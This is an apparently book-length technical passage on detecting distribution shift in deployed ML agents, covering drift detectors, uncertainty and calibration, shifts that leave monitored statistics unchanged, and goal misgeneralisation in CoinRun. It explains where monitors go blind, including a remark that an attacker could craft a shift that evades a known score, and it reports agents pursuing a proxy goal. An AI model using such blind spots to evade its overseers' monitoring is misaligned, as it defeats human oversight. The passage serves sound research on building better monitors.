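Nguyen and colleagues used hospital data to test whether D3M would avoid raising alarms over harmless drift. They trained the mortality model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on data from each later half-year. Performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods they compared it with. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data. Performance dropped clearly, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the shift. For an operator of a similar system, the main benefit of D3M would be fewer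 needless alarms.

Disagreement-based detection works only if the model can readily learn a different answer, which helps explain the poor results for ensembles of decision trees in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*. The paper's method splits each batch of inputs into an earlier and a later half and makes a copy of the ensemble for each. It trains each copy on its half, using the reverse of the ensemble's own predictions as labels. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether disagreement among the members differs between the two copies.

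On one stream with abrupt drifts, an ensemble of small neural networks detected the drifts after an average of 490 cases and raised no false alarms. An ensemble of decision trees took 2,000 cases and raised 18 false alarms. The paper attributes the difference to how the trees learn. They mostly add new branches, which they can't undo, and hardly adjust existing ones, so a batch of reversed labels may change their predictions very little. In that case the trees agree because they are rigid, and the operator can't conclude from their agreement that the old data determine the answers.

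On the same stream, six detectors that used labels to monitor the model's errors raised between zero and eight false alarms each, while five that monitored only the inputs raised between 40 and 190. The error-based detectors weren't always faster, with average delays ranging from 57 to 1,209 cases, but their alarms were far more likely to mean that something had gone wrong.

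## Whether unfamiliar inputs make an agent unsure

Monitoring uncertainty works only if unfamiliar inputs make the agent less sure and familiar ones do not, and neither is guaranteed. The ticket router is rightly unsure about "I can't open my invoice", which is a familiar kind of ticket. But it mistakenly sends an unfamiliar ticket, about a speaker that "won't charge", to billing with high confidence. An alarm on entropy would flag the familiar ticket and miss the unfamiliar one.

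### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

Training adjusts the router's probabilities until they match how often each queue was correct for similar tickets. If 40% of the tickets about unopenable invoices belonged in billing, the ideal output for billing is 0.40. More data will not change that, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. For a ticket unlike anything in the training data, there is no frequency to match, so training hardly constrains the output. The probabilities then depend on whatever features the new ticket shares with old ones. They also have to add up to 1 across the three queues, so the router cannot output "none of these".

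Comparing several versions of a model separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one version of a router assigns a probability of 0.9 to billing and 0.1 to technical faults, and another assigns 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is (0.6, 0.4), which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The two versions have entropies of 0.325 and 0.611, and the mean of these, 0.468, is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.205 comes from disagreement between the versions and is the epistemic part. A single router that outputs (0.6, 0.4) also has an entropy of 0.673, but an operator can't tell from its output how much of that is epistemic.

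Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured both kinds of failure in image classifiers. Many photographs in ImageNet show objects from more than one class, so a model can rightly be unsure which label applies. Uncertainty separated these familiar photographs from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models were also as sure about pictures of striped textures, a category they had not learned, as about ordinary ImageNet pictures.

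In a smaller experiment, researchers trained a classifier to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. Its embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because its training had not required the features that distinguish the two. A detector that used distances between embeddings to identify the dogs as unfamiliar had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. An input monitor that uses embeddings from the agent's own network can therefore fail in the same way.

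### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Some networks become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region it never leaves. From then on, each raw score changes at a constant rate. Unless the two leading scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap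 between them grows without limit, and softmax turns a large gap into a probability close to 1.

Suppose there are two queues with raw scores of 2a and a, where a grows as the input moves outward. The confidence is

e^(2a) / (e^(2a) + e^a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

| a | Raw scores | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 10 and 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20 and 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

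The proof matters most for agents that read numbers with no natural upper limit. Suppose the router uses a ReLU network that also reads the amount of a disputed charge, and the company starts serving customers in Japan, where the same charge in yen is a much larger number. The router may become more confident about these tickets because the amounts are so far outside the range in its training data, and an entropy monitor would then rank them among the easiest tickets.

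The proof does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. It also does not cover a new topic in a ticket of ordinary length, or an unusual combination of ordinary values. It applies only to piecewise linear networks, which excludes the transformers behind language models. Some classifiers do become unsure when an input is unfamiliar. A radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them.

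Hein and colleagues also tested their result on images by multiplying pictures of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a classifier of ten kinds of object. They then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. All four classifiers they tested were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures, so the limit on pixel values offers little protection against inputs made this way.

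Ordinary unfamiliar photographs were less of a problem. The classifier for ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 0.95 on new pictures of those objects and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. Its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.85, but it was still highly confident about many house numbers.

### Policy entropy in new surroundings

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether unfamiliar inputs make an agent unsure, using the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps towards a coin at the far right of a level, avoiding obstacles, gaps and moving enemies. A program can generate any number of new levels. The researchers reasoned that playing well usually means not acting at random, so training should lower policy entropy in the situations the agent practises. High entropy would then indicate a situation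 it has not practised.

The researchers trained 40 agents, each on four levels for 2.5 million steps, and kept the eight that reached the game's maximum score. Each of the eight then played for about 30,000 steps on the four levels it had trained on and about 10,000 steps on newly generated levels. The researchers measured how well policy entropy separated the two sets of screens, once with the policy saved after the first of 150 training updates and once with the policy saved after the last.

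Entropy from the first update gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.78 across the eight agents, with a median of 0.74. Entropy from the fully trained policy gave 0.52 to 0.76, with a median of 0.63. Three detectors that learned from the screens alone had higher medians than the fully trained policy, at 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69.

The result counts against Sedlmeier and colleagues' hypothesis, although they present it as a success for policy entropy. Entropy fell during training, as they predicted, but detection requires it to fall more on the practised levels than on others, and the longer-trained policy separated the two less well. After one update an agent can hardly play the game, so its entropy cannot show which situations it has mastered.

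The researchers suggest that the network first learns general visual features, which help to tell levels apart, and later focuses on those that matter for winning. If so, the early policy acted as a rough input monitor. An operator could keep it for that purpose, but it would measure how unusual a screen looks, not how unsure the deployed agent is.

The experiment used one game and one training algorithm, and it measured whether inputs were new, not whether the agent made mistakes on them. An agent that has learned to jump over gaps may be right to be confident at a gap in a new level.

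*YRC-Bench* (2025) looks at whether uncertainty is useful for preventing mistakes. A weak agent must decide when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments, including CoinRun and several robot tasks. Rules based on the agent's outputs, such as confidence, margin and entropy, clearly beat a learned novelty detector in 10 of the 19 environments. This agrees with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), in which an agent that asked for help when unsure did better than one that never asked.

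But no method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several. The benchmark also included controllers trained to decide when to call the expert. In 15 environments, controllers that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The benchmark paper's explanation is that an agent trained only to do its task alone may not learn much usable information about its own uncertainty.

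### Disagreement among models of the environment

Another way to measure an agent's uncertainty is to train several copies of it, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) did this in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using altered versions of tasks in which the agent failed. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, disagreement detected a pole four times the usual length with an average AUROC of 0.88. In a similar task with a swinging pendulum, the AUROC was only about 0.6 for a pole one tenth of the usual length.

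Larger changes did not always cause more disagreement. In Pong, the ensemble's best AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.83 as the researchers added more random noise to the screen. But it fell from 0.91 to 0.84 with stronger blurring and from 0.82 to 0.63 with coarser pixels.

A more recent benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. One detector measures how much several models disagree about the next state, and another measures how far the actual next state is from the closest prediction. To catch 95% of the abnormal steps, the disagreement detector would have to flag 64% of normal steps and the prediction-error detector 38%, averaged over nine kinds of fault. At that setting, both would raise too many false alarms to be practical for judging single steps.

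In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the same researchers then compared 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The faults included noisy sensors and a stuck actuator.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among models that predict the next state | 0.864 |
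| Prediction error of a single model | 0.911 |
| Prediction error of an ensemble of probabilistic models | 0.917 |
| The researchers' own method, which also models transitions in reverse | 0.958 |

Even the single model's prediction error did better than disagreement in all six environments. Prediction error has the advantage of using the next observation, which can reveal a fault that none of the models expected, but the agent has already acted by then. Neither benchmark tests the policy's own entropy.

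### Calibration under growing shift

When confidence falls on shifted inputs, it may fall much less than accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using networks that are now old. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also replaced some of the input categories of a model that predicts ad clicks with random ones.

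Their measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions sorted by confidence. A group with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of this error over all the shifted versions of each dataset.

| Method | Ten kinds of object | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
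| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On both sets of photographs, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew, which is a serious problem for the accuracy estimates based on confidence. For the plain network on small photographs, a quarter of the distorted versions had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 29 percentage points or more.

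Temperature scaling is the easiest fix. It divides every raw score by a constant T, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on normal data. This worked well for mild distortions, but the constant was wrong for strong ones, and on the advertising data it made calibration worse. It can't solve the ReLU problem either. With T = 2, the two-queue example still reaches a confidence of 0.99995, but at a = 20 instead of a = 10. With only two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how confidence ranks inputs, so the AUROC of a detector that uses confidence stays the same.

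Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did best on strongly distorted photographs. Five networks gave most of the benefit but needed five times the computation and storage of one, and making a single network larger did not help as much. On the advertising data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than the plain network. In another test, classifiers trained on ten groups of bacteria were given a mixture that included DNA from 60 groups they had not been trained on. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the cases to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9.

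### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better calibration would not solve the underlying problem. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is correct, but novelty detection requires determining whether the input comes from a different distribution. A model trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence, because nothing in its training required it to learn what a dog looks like.

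They tested 14 image models, including several modern designs, with ImageNet as the familiar data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The result was similar for confidence, entropy, the largest raw score and the energy score. The energy score is

energy = −ln Σ e^(raw score)

and a low value is supposed to mean that the input is familiar. Unlike softmax, it reflects the overall size of the raw scores, so it is −6.7 for (6, 6, 2) and −1.7 for (1, 1, −3). This can help when unfamiliar inputs produce weak evidence for every class. But when raw scores of 2a and a grow far from the data, energy falls from about −2.3 at a = 1 to −20 at a = 10, so the most distant input looks the most familiar.

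Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the models' embeddings, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor would not have. Even with the largest model, DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on the hardest comparison. They treat this score as an upper limit for any detector that uses the same embeddings, although a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

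Their objection also applies to epistemic uncertainty. As familiar data accumulate, disagreement between all plausible versions of a model shrinks towards zero, so it no longer reveals unfamiliar inputs. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a detector that allowed for uncertainty in the model's last layer got worse as familiar training data were added, until it did about as well as one that ignored this uncertainty. Real ensembles have limited data, so their disagreement may stay well above zero, which is consistent with the gains that Ovadia and colleagues measured.

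The argument is strongest against using uncertainty to find new classes. It is weaker if the operator wants to find mistakes, because a model that handles an unfamiliar input correctly should be confident about it. In one of the paper's tests, the language model BART had learned from one collection of sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. At the same 95% setting, uncertainty missed more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so BART may have been right to be confident about many of them. Uncertainty also missed 92% of the pairs from QNLI, which is harder to justify because QNLI poses a different task, matching questions with sentences that may answer them.

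### Training on outliers

Developers can also train a model to give low confidence to inputs from outside its task. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch random noise and penalised the network for confident predictions on those images. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then penalised its confidence on the altered image. The table gives the AUROC of confidence for the classifier that recognises ten kinds of object.

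| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Random noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

The training nearly solved noise detection and greatly improved detection of house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on normal images. It did not improve detection of other objects or classrooms, which look more like the familiar photographs. The ReLU proof still applied, so high confidence was still possible, but the median factor by which noise pictures had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

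Using real images as outliers has a different drawback. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about a separate collection of photographs, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. For an agent that has to keep working in fog or with a new camera, that loss could outweigh the improved detection.

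An extra "none of these" class has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice. If the ticket router learned an "other" queue from spam and job applications, it would probably recognise new spam but might still send the first questions about wireless speakers to billing.

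## Structured changes that leave the statistics unchanged

A monitor can miss a change in how features occur together or in which answers are right, because each new ticket may still resemble many old ones and the router's confidence may stay the same. If the monitor's statistic has the same distribution before and after the change, neither more data nor a lower threshold will help detect it.

### What a summary discards

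Every monitor reduces an input to some summary, such as the router's confidence, the length of the message or an embedding. If P is the distribution of current inputs, Q is the reference distribution and s is the summary, the KL divergence between the inputs splits into two parts:

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P_s ‖ Q_s) + average of KL(P(x | s) ‖ Q(x | s))

KL(P_s ‖ Q_s) measures how much the distribution of the summary has changed. The other term measures how much the distribution of inputs that share the same summary has changed, averaged over current inputs. Neither term can be negative, so the summary never diverges more than the inputs do, which is the data-processing inequality. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, calls the first term the detectable component of a shift and the second the cryptic component.

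Suppose a ticket router gives a confidence of 0.9 to tickets about double charges and lost passwords, and 0.6 to everything else. Double charges fall from 50% of tickets to 30%, lost passwords rise from 30% to 50%, and the rest stay at 20%. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of ticket types is about 0.10 nats. But 80% of tickets still get a confidence of 0.9 and 20% still get 0.6, so the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of confidence is zero. The mean, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and CUSUM are all computed from these confidences, so none of them can detect the change, however many tickets the operator collects.

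Hallberg Szabadváry's experiment shows how much the inputs can change while a summary stays the same. He trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, with 92.6% accuracy, and used its confidence as the summary. His monitor ranks the classifier's confidence on each new image against its confidence on earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets imaginary money that some ranks will come up more often than others, so a growing balance is evidence of a shift.

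When ordinary handwritten letters replaced the digits, the monitor's balance grew exponentially. A second stream replaced each digit in a test stream with a letter picked at random from the five whose confidence was closest to that digit's. The monitor's balance on this stream was indistinguishable from its balance on digits.

An attacker who knows which score the operator monitors could arrange a shift like this. Such a shift is unlikely to happen by accident with images, but much simpler changes can have the same effect without an attacker.

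### Two features that stop agreeing

Suppose the company's tickets are split evenly by channel (A), app or website, and by subject (B), technical faults or billing. A and B agree when an app ticket is about a fault or a website ticket is about billing, which is true of 90% of tickets in the reference data. The right queue depends only on B, but the router has learned to use only A. It sends every app ticket to technical faults and every website ticket to billing, with a confidence of 0.9.

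The company then moves its payment pages into the app and its troubleshooting guide to the website. Agreement falls to 10%.

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tickets from the app | 50% | 50% |
| Share of tickets about technical faults | 50% | 50% |
| Share sent to each queue | 50% | 50% |
| Router's confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Router's entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of tickets on which A and B agree | 90% | 10% |
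| Router's accuracy | 90% | 10% |

Average confidence and difference of confidences still estimate accuracy at 90%. An ensemble would not help either if every copy had learned to use the channel.

The joint distribution of A and B does reveal the change. Each of the two agreeing combinations falls from 45% of tickets to 5%, and each of the other two rises from 5% to 45%, so

KL(current ‖ reference) = 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.05) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.45) ≈ 1.76 nats

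This shift is large enough that an operator could detect it from five tickets by checking whether the two features agree. An alarm that goes off when the features agree on at most two of the five has a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and detects the change 99.1% of the time. Monitoring the two features separately would never detect it, because the whole divergence lies in how B depends on A.

The type of shift in this example also depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the channel and the subject together, this is covariate shift, because the right queue for each combination has not changed. If the input is only the channel, it is concept drift, because most app tickets used to belong in technical faults and now belong in billing. An operator can therefore sometimes make concept drift detectable by monitoring a feature that the agent doesn't use.

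### When only the right answer changes

Now suppose A and B still agree on 90% of tickets, but the two support teams exchange duties, so every ticket belongs in the opposite queue. The router's accuracy again falls from 90% to 10%, and this time even the joint KL divergence is zero. A label-free monitor calculates its statistics from the tickets and from the router's outputs, which depend only on the tickets. The tickets have the same distribution as before, so every such statistic does too.

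Accuracy could also have risen. If the company had assigned one team to the app and the other to the website, the correct queue would depend only on the channel, and the router would always choose it. The same unlabelled tickets are therefore consistent with an accuracy of 10%, 90% or 100%.

This explains the impossibility result of Garg and colleagues. They assume that the operator knows exactly both the old joint distribution of inputs and answers and the new distribution of inputs. Even then, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs unless this knowledge, together with an assumption about the shift, determines the new probability of each answer given each input. Covariate shift and class-prior shift are two such assumptions, but the operator has to know which applies.

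Suppose, for example, that a router sends tickets containing the word "invoice" to billing and the rest to technical faults. Half of all tickets are about billing, and the word appears in 90% of billing tickets and 30% of technical tickets. Overall, 60% of tickets contain the word, and the router misroutes 20% of all tickets. Later, the share of tickets containing the word rises to 78%.

- Under covariate shift, the router still gets 25% of tickets with the word wrong and 12.5% of the others. The new error rate is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5%, or about 22%.
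- Under class-prior shift, the word is still in 90% of billing tickets and 30% of technical ones, so billing's share must have risen to 80%. The new error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%.

The error rate has risen under one assumption and fallen under the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with continuous inputs, where any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

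Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a version of this test on 1.37 million real loans from Lending Club. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 to predict which borrowers would default, then tracked four statistics for each year from 2009 to 2018: the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of the input features, the entropy of the predictions and the distribution of confidence. To simulate concept drift, he flipped the recorded outcome of 3% of loans in 2009 and raised the share in steps to 25% from 2013 onwards. None of the four statistics changed at all in any year.

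Solozobov presents this as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. It can't be more than that, because monitors that don't read the labels must give the same values when only the labels change. Solozobov's companion study of about 590,000 card transactions found the same blind spot, which matters more in fraud detection because fraudsters have a reason to make their transactions look legitimate.

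The loan data also show how monitors can fail when the inputs do change. The borrower population changed so much over the decade that the PSI of the features was above 0.5, twice the alarm threshold, in every year. From 2012, all four monitors were above their thresholds without any artificial change, so their combined alarm could not rise further. When Solozobov added random noise to three features, both PSI values for 2013 rose, but entropy fell from 0.765 to 0.736. An operator watching only entropy would have thought the model was becoming more certain, even though its inputs were less reliable.

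He suggests comparing several models to detect some of this hidden drift. This could work if the models use features that the monitor doesn't track. But if the full inputs have the same distribution and nobody retrains the models, their predictions will differ exactly as often as before.

### A test with language models

In class-prior shift, the inputs change, but each one still looks normal. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested which monitors can detect this shift, using two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and the larger Qwen3-4B. The models choose from a numbered list of options and give each a probability, as they would when routing a support ticket. The researchers first fine-tuned them on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions and answering school science questions.

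Each test stream began with 200 normal items. In the next 200, either 25%, 50% or all of the items came from a shifted source. The researchers ran 50 streams for each source and each share. They tested four kinds of shift:

- **Domain shift:** customer messages to a bank with 77 possible intents, financial news with 20 topics, or exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.
- **Emerging classes:** requests to an assistant, half of which fitted none of the specific options.
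- **Class-prior shift:** the familiar news stories, with the most common topic 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest.
- **Changed options:** familiar questions with the list of options altered, for example by rewording them or adding a near-duplicate.

Most of the monitors ran CUSUM on a signal such as confidence, entropy or the distance between an item's embedding and the nearest reference embeddings. Another signal was a learned risk score, which combined several measures to predict whether an answer was wrong. A separate test compared how often the model chose each label in the latest 50 items with the reference shares. The table gives the share of streams in which the shift was detected when all later items were shifted, for the smaller model and then the larger.

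| What the monitor used | Domain shift | Emerging classes | Class-prior shift | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| Entropy | 33% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 5% | 4% / 4% |
| Embedding distance | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| Risk score, CUSUM | 99% / 97% | 100% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 36% / 20% | 7% / 3% |
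| Risk score, Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 97% / 99% | 100% / 96% | 0% / 0% | 31% / 33% | 3% / 7% |
| Predicted labels | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

The test on predicted labels detected class-prior shift after an average of about 36 items. When half of the later items were shifted, it still detected the shift in 80% of streams with the smaller model and 86% with the larger. No other monitor detected it in more than 1% of streams at either level of shift. The news stories looked like earlier ones and the models were just as confident about them, so the signals for individual items did not change.

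Predicted labels work here because the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes as before. In the "invoice" example, if b is billing's share of all tickets, the router sends a share of 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) to the billing queue, so any change in b changes the share sent there. If billing rises from 50% to 80% of tickets, the share sent to billing rises from 60% to 78%, or from 30 to 39 tickets in a window of 50. This increase is significant in a single test at the 5% level.

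Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on predicted labels were much less sensitive to shift than tests on full output probabilities, but most of their shifts altered the images themselves. Neither result means that predicted labels are better or worse in general. A test on predicted labels also fails in the example with the app and the website, because the router still sends half of the tickets to each queue.

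The embedding monitor's near-total failure to detect changed options follows from the data-processing inequality. The embedding used only the text of the question, so a new list of options could not affect it.

The gap between confidence and entropy under domain shift is more surprising. The number of options may partly explain it. Entropy is normalised, which usually means dividing it by its maximum for that number of options. A model that gives 0.8 to one of four options and splits the rest evenly has a normalised entropy of 0.52. A model that gives 0.6 to one of 77 options and splits the rest evenly has 0.55. Confidence is much lower in the second case, but normalised entropy is barely higher. However, the number of options can't fully explain why confidence did so well. Its average detection rate was so high that it must have detected more than 90% of the streams with MMLU questions,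 which have only four options.

The researchers set each alarm so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift would trigger it. On 50 new streams, the test on predicted labels gave false alarms on 6% with the smaller model and 10% (five streams) with the larger. Even if the true rate were 5%, five or more false alarms would occur about one time in ten, so the experiment is too small to show whether the test exceeds its target.

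It is also unclear whether the class-prior shift did any harm. Saeed and colleagues write that it did not reduce accuracy, but before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B was right on 86.3% of news stories with the most unbalanced mix of topics, compared with 91.1% on the normal mix of four tasks. A fair comparison would also need its accuracy on news stories with the usual balance of topics, which neither figure measures.

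The full system answers only when the risk score is below a limit chosen to keep errors to 10% of its answers, and it switches to a stricter limit after an alarm. On MMLU questions with the smaller model, 44% of its streams exceeded the 10% error rate after the shift, compared with 98% for a simpler system that kept the same limit throughout. With the larger model, 84% and 100% did. On emerging classes with the smaller model, the full system did worse than the simpler one, with 38% of streams exceeding the 10% error rate compared with 20%, because it answered fewer questions without being right more often.

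A separate test removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining option was wrong. Both models still answered about 60% of these questions. A system with a well-designed limit on risk can therefore still answer confidently when no good answer is available.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A reinforcement learning agent can also learn to use one feature in place of another. In CoinRun, the video game that Sedlmeier and colleagues used to test policy entropy, the coin is normally at the far right of the level, so running right and going to the coin earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

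The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the intended one. This can happen only if training is varied enough to teach skills that carry over and pursuing some easier goal earns nearly the same reward during training. Varied scenery alone does not prevent it, because the coin can still be at the end of every level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

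Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the coin had little effect on a standard agent in *CoinRun*. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers think the agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Anyone who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the agent was trying to reach the coin and often failing.

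*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested whether such an agent would ask for help in time. A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, acted as the expert. When the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose its next action. The researchers tried five signals: confidence, the largest raw score, entropy, and the probability and raw score of the action the agent picked. They set the thresholds on levels with the coin in its usual place and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels with the coin moved.

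Asking for help improved the results with all five signals, and no signal was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking at random worked significantly better than any of the five signals for the same number of requests. The researchers suspect this is because more of the random requests came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

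They also tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map normal inputs close to a single point and flags inputs that land far from it. On raw screen images, it barely beat the uncertainty signals, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, but still only about as well as asking at random, and its requests had no clear connection with the coin.

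To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two controllers on the levels with moved coins, although an operator normally could not do this. Both did far better than every other method. The controller that received the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The controller that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was in view and 13.4% when it was not. It asked mostly near ledges, where the expert's choice of jump often led to the coin.

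The researchers conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn the full reward without detecting where the coin was, so training did not reinforce recognising it. If this is right, statistics calculated from those features cannot respond to the coin's position, only to later consequences, such as the agent reaching the wall without the level ending.

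This explanation fits the results well, but the evidence is indirect. Asking near ledges worked so well that the controller may have needed little information about the coin, even if the features contained some. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the features would be a more direct test. The paper also blames the training algorithm, PPO, for ignoring whatever is not immediately relevant to the reward. That seems too broad, because Langosco and colleagues also used PPO, and a few levels with moved coins were enough to change what their agents learned.

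The follow-up, *YRC-Bench*, covers many more environments but doesn't repeat the test with the moved coin. Its new CoinRun levels differ in difficulty. In the first version of the work, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help and trained or tuned more than 2,600 controllers. They couldn't use the expert or the new tasks to choose thresholds, so they had an undertrained copy of the agent ask the fully trained agent for help on the original tasks.

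This worked better than expected. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead made little difference in most of the 19 environments, although CoinRun was an exception. Controllers trained directly on the new tasks did much better than the threshold rules in 10 environments. A rule with one threshold on one signal is therefore too simple to close most of the gap, even with a better threshold. But those controllers had practised with the expert on the new tasks, so their results show how much improvement is possible, not what an operator could achieve before deployment.

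### Monitoring what the agent ignores

The obvious response is to monitor more information than the agent uses. For the ticket router, this means tracking combinations of features, such as the share of app tickets that are about billing, as well as each feature separately. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would limit each pair's false-alarm rate to about 0.03%. The change in the app example is large enough to detect at that rate with a few more tickets, but a small change might not be.

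Tracking pairs of features can also miss changes that involve three. Suppose three yes-or-no features each have a 50% share of "yes", and any two of them agree half the time. In the reference data, the number of "yes" values in a ticket is always even, and later it is always odd. Every ticket now has a combination that never occurred before, but no single feature and no pair has changed. There are already 1,140 sets of three among 20 features, so an operator can't keep checking every combination as the sets get larger.

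A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can search for such combinations itself. In theory, the ideal summary for detecting a particular shift is the ratio of the current density to the reference density, which such a classifier estimates. Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the cryptic part of the divergence is then zero, so the summary keeps everything that would help detect that shift. But the ratio is specific to one shift, and a different shift could leave it unchanged, so the operator has to retrain the classifier on recent data. The classifier can also only find differences in the features it receives. If it receives the agent's internal features, and those discard the coin, it can't learn anything about the coin.

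For this reason, at least one monitor should read the original observations or use a network trained separately from the agent. Controllers in *YRC-Bench* did better in most environments when they could use the raw observations. But the Deep SVDD results show that raw observations are not enough if the important object is small and the detector gives every part of the screen similar weight. An operator who knows that the coin matters could track its position directly.

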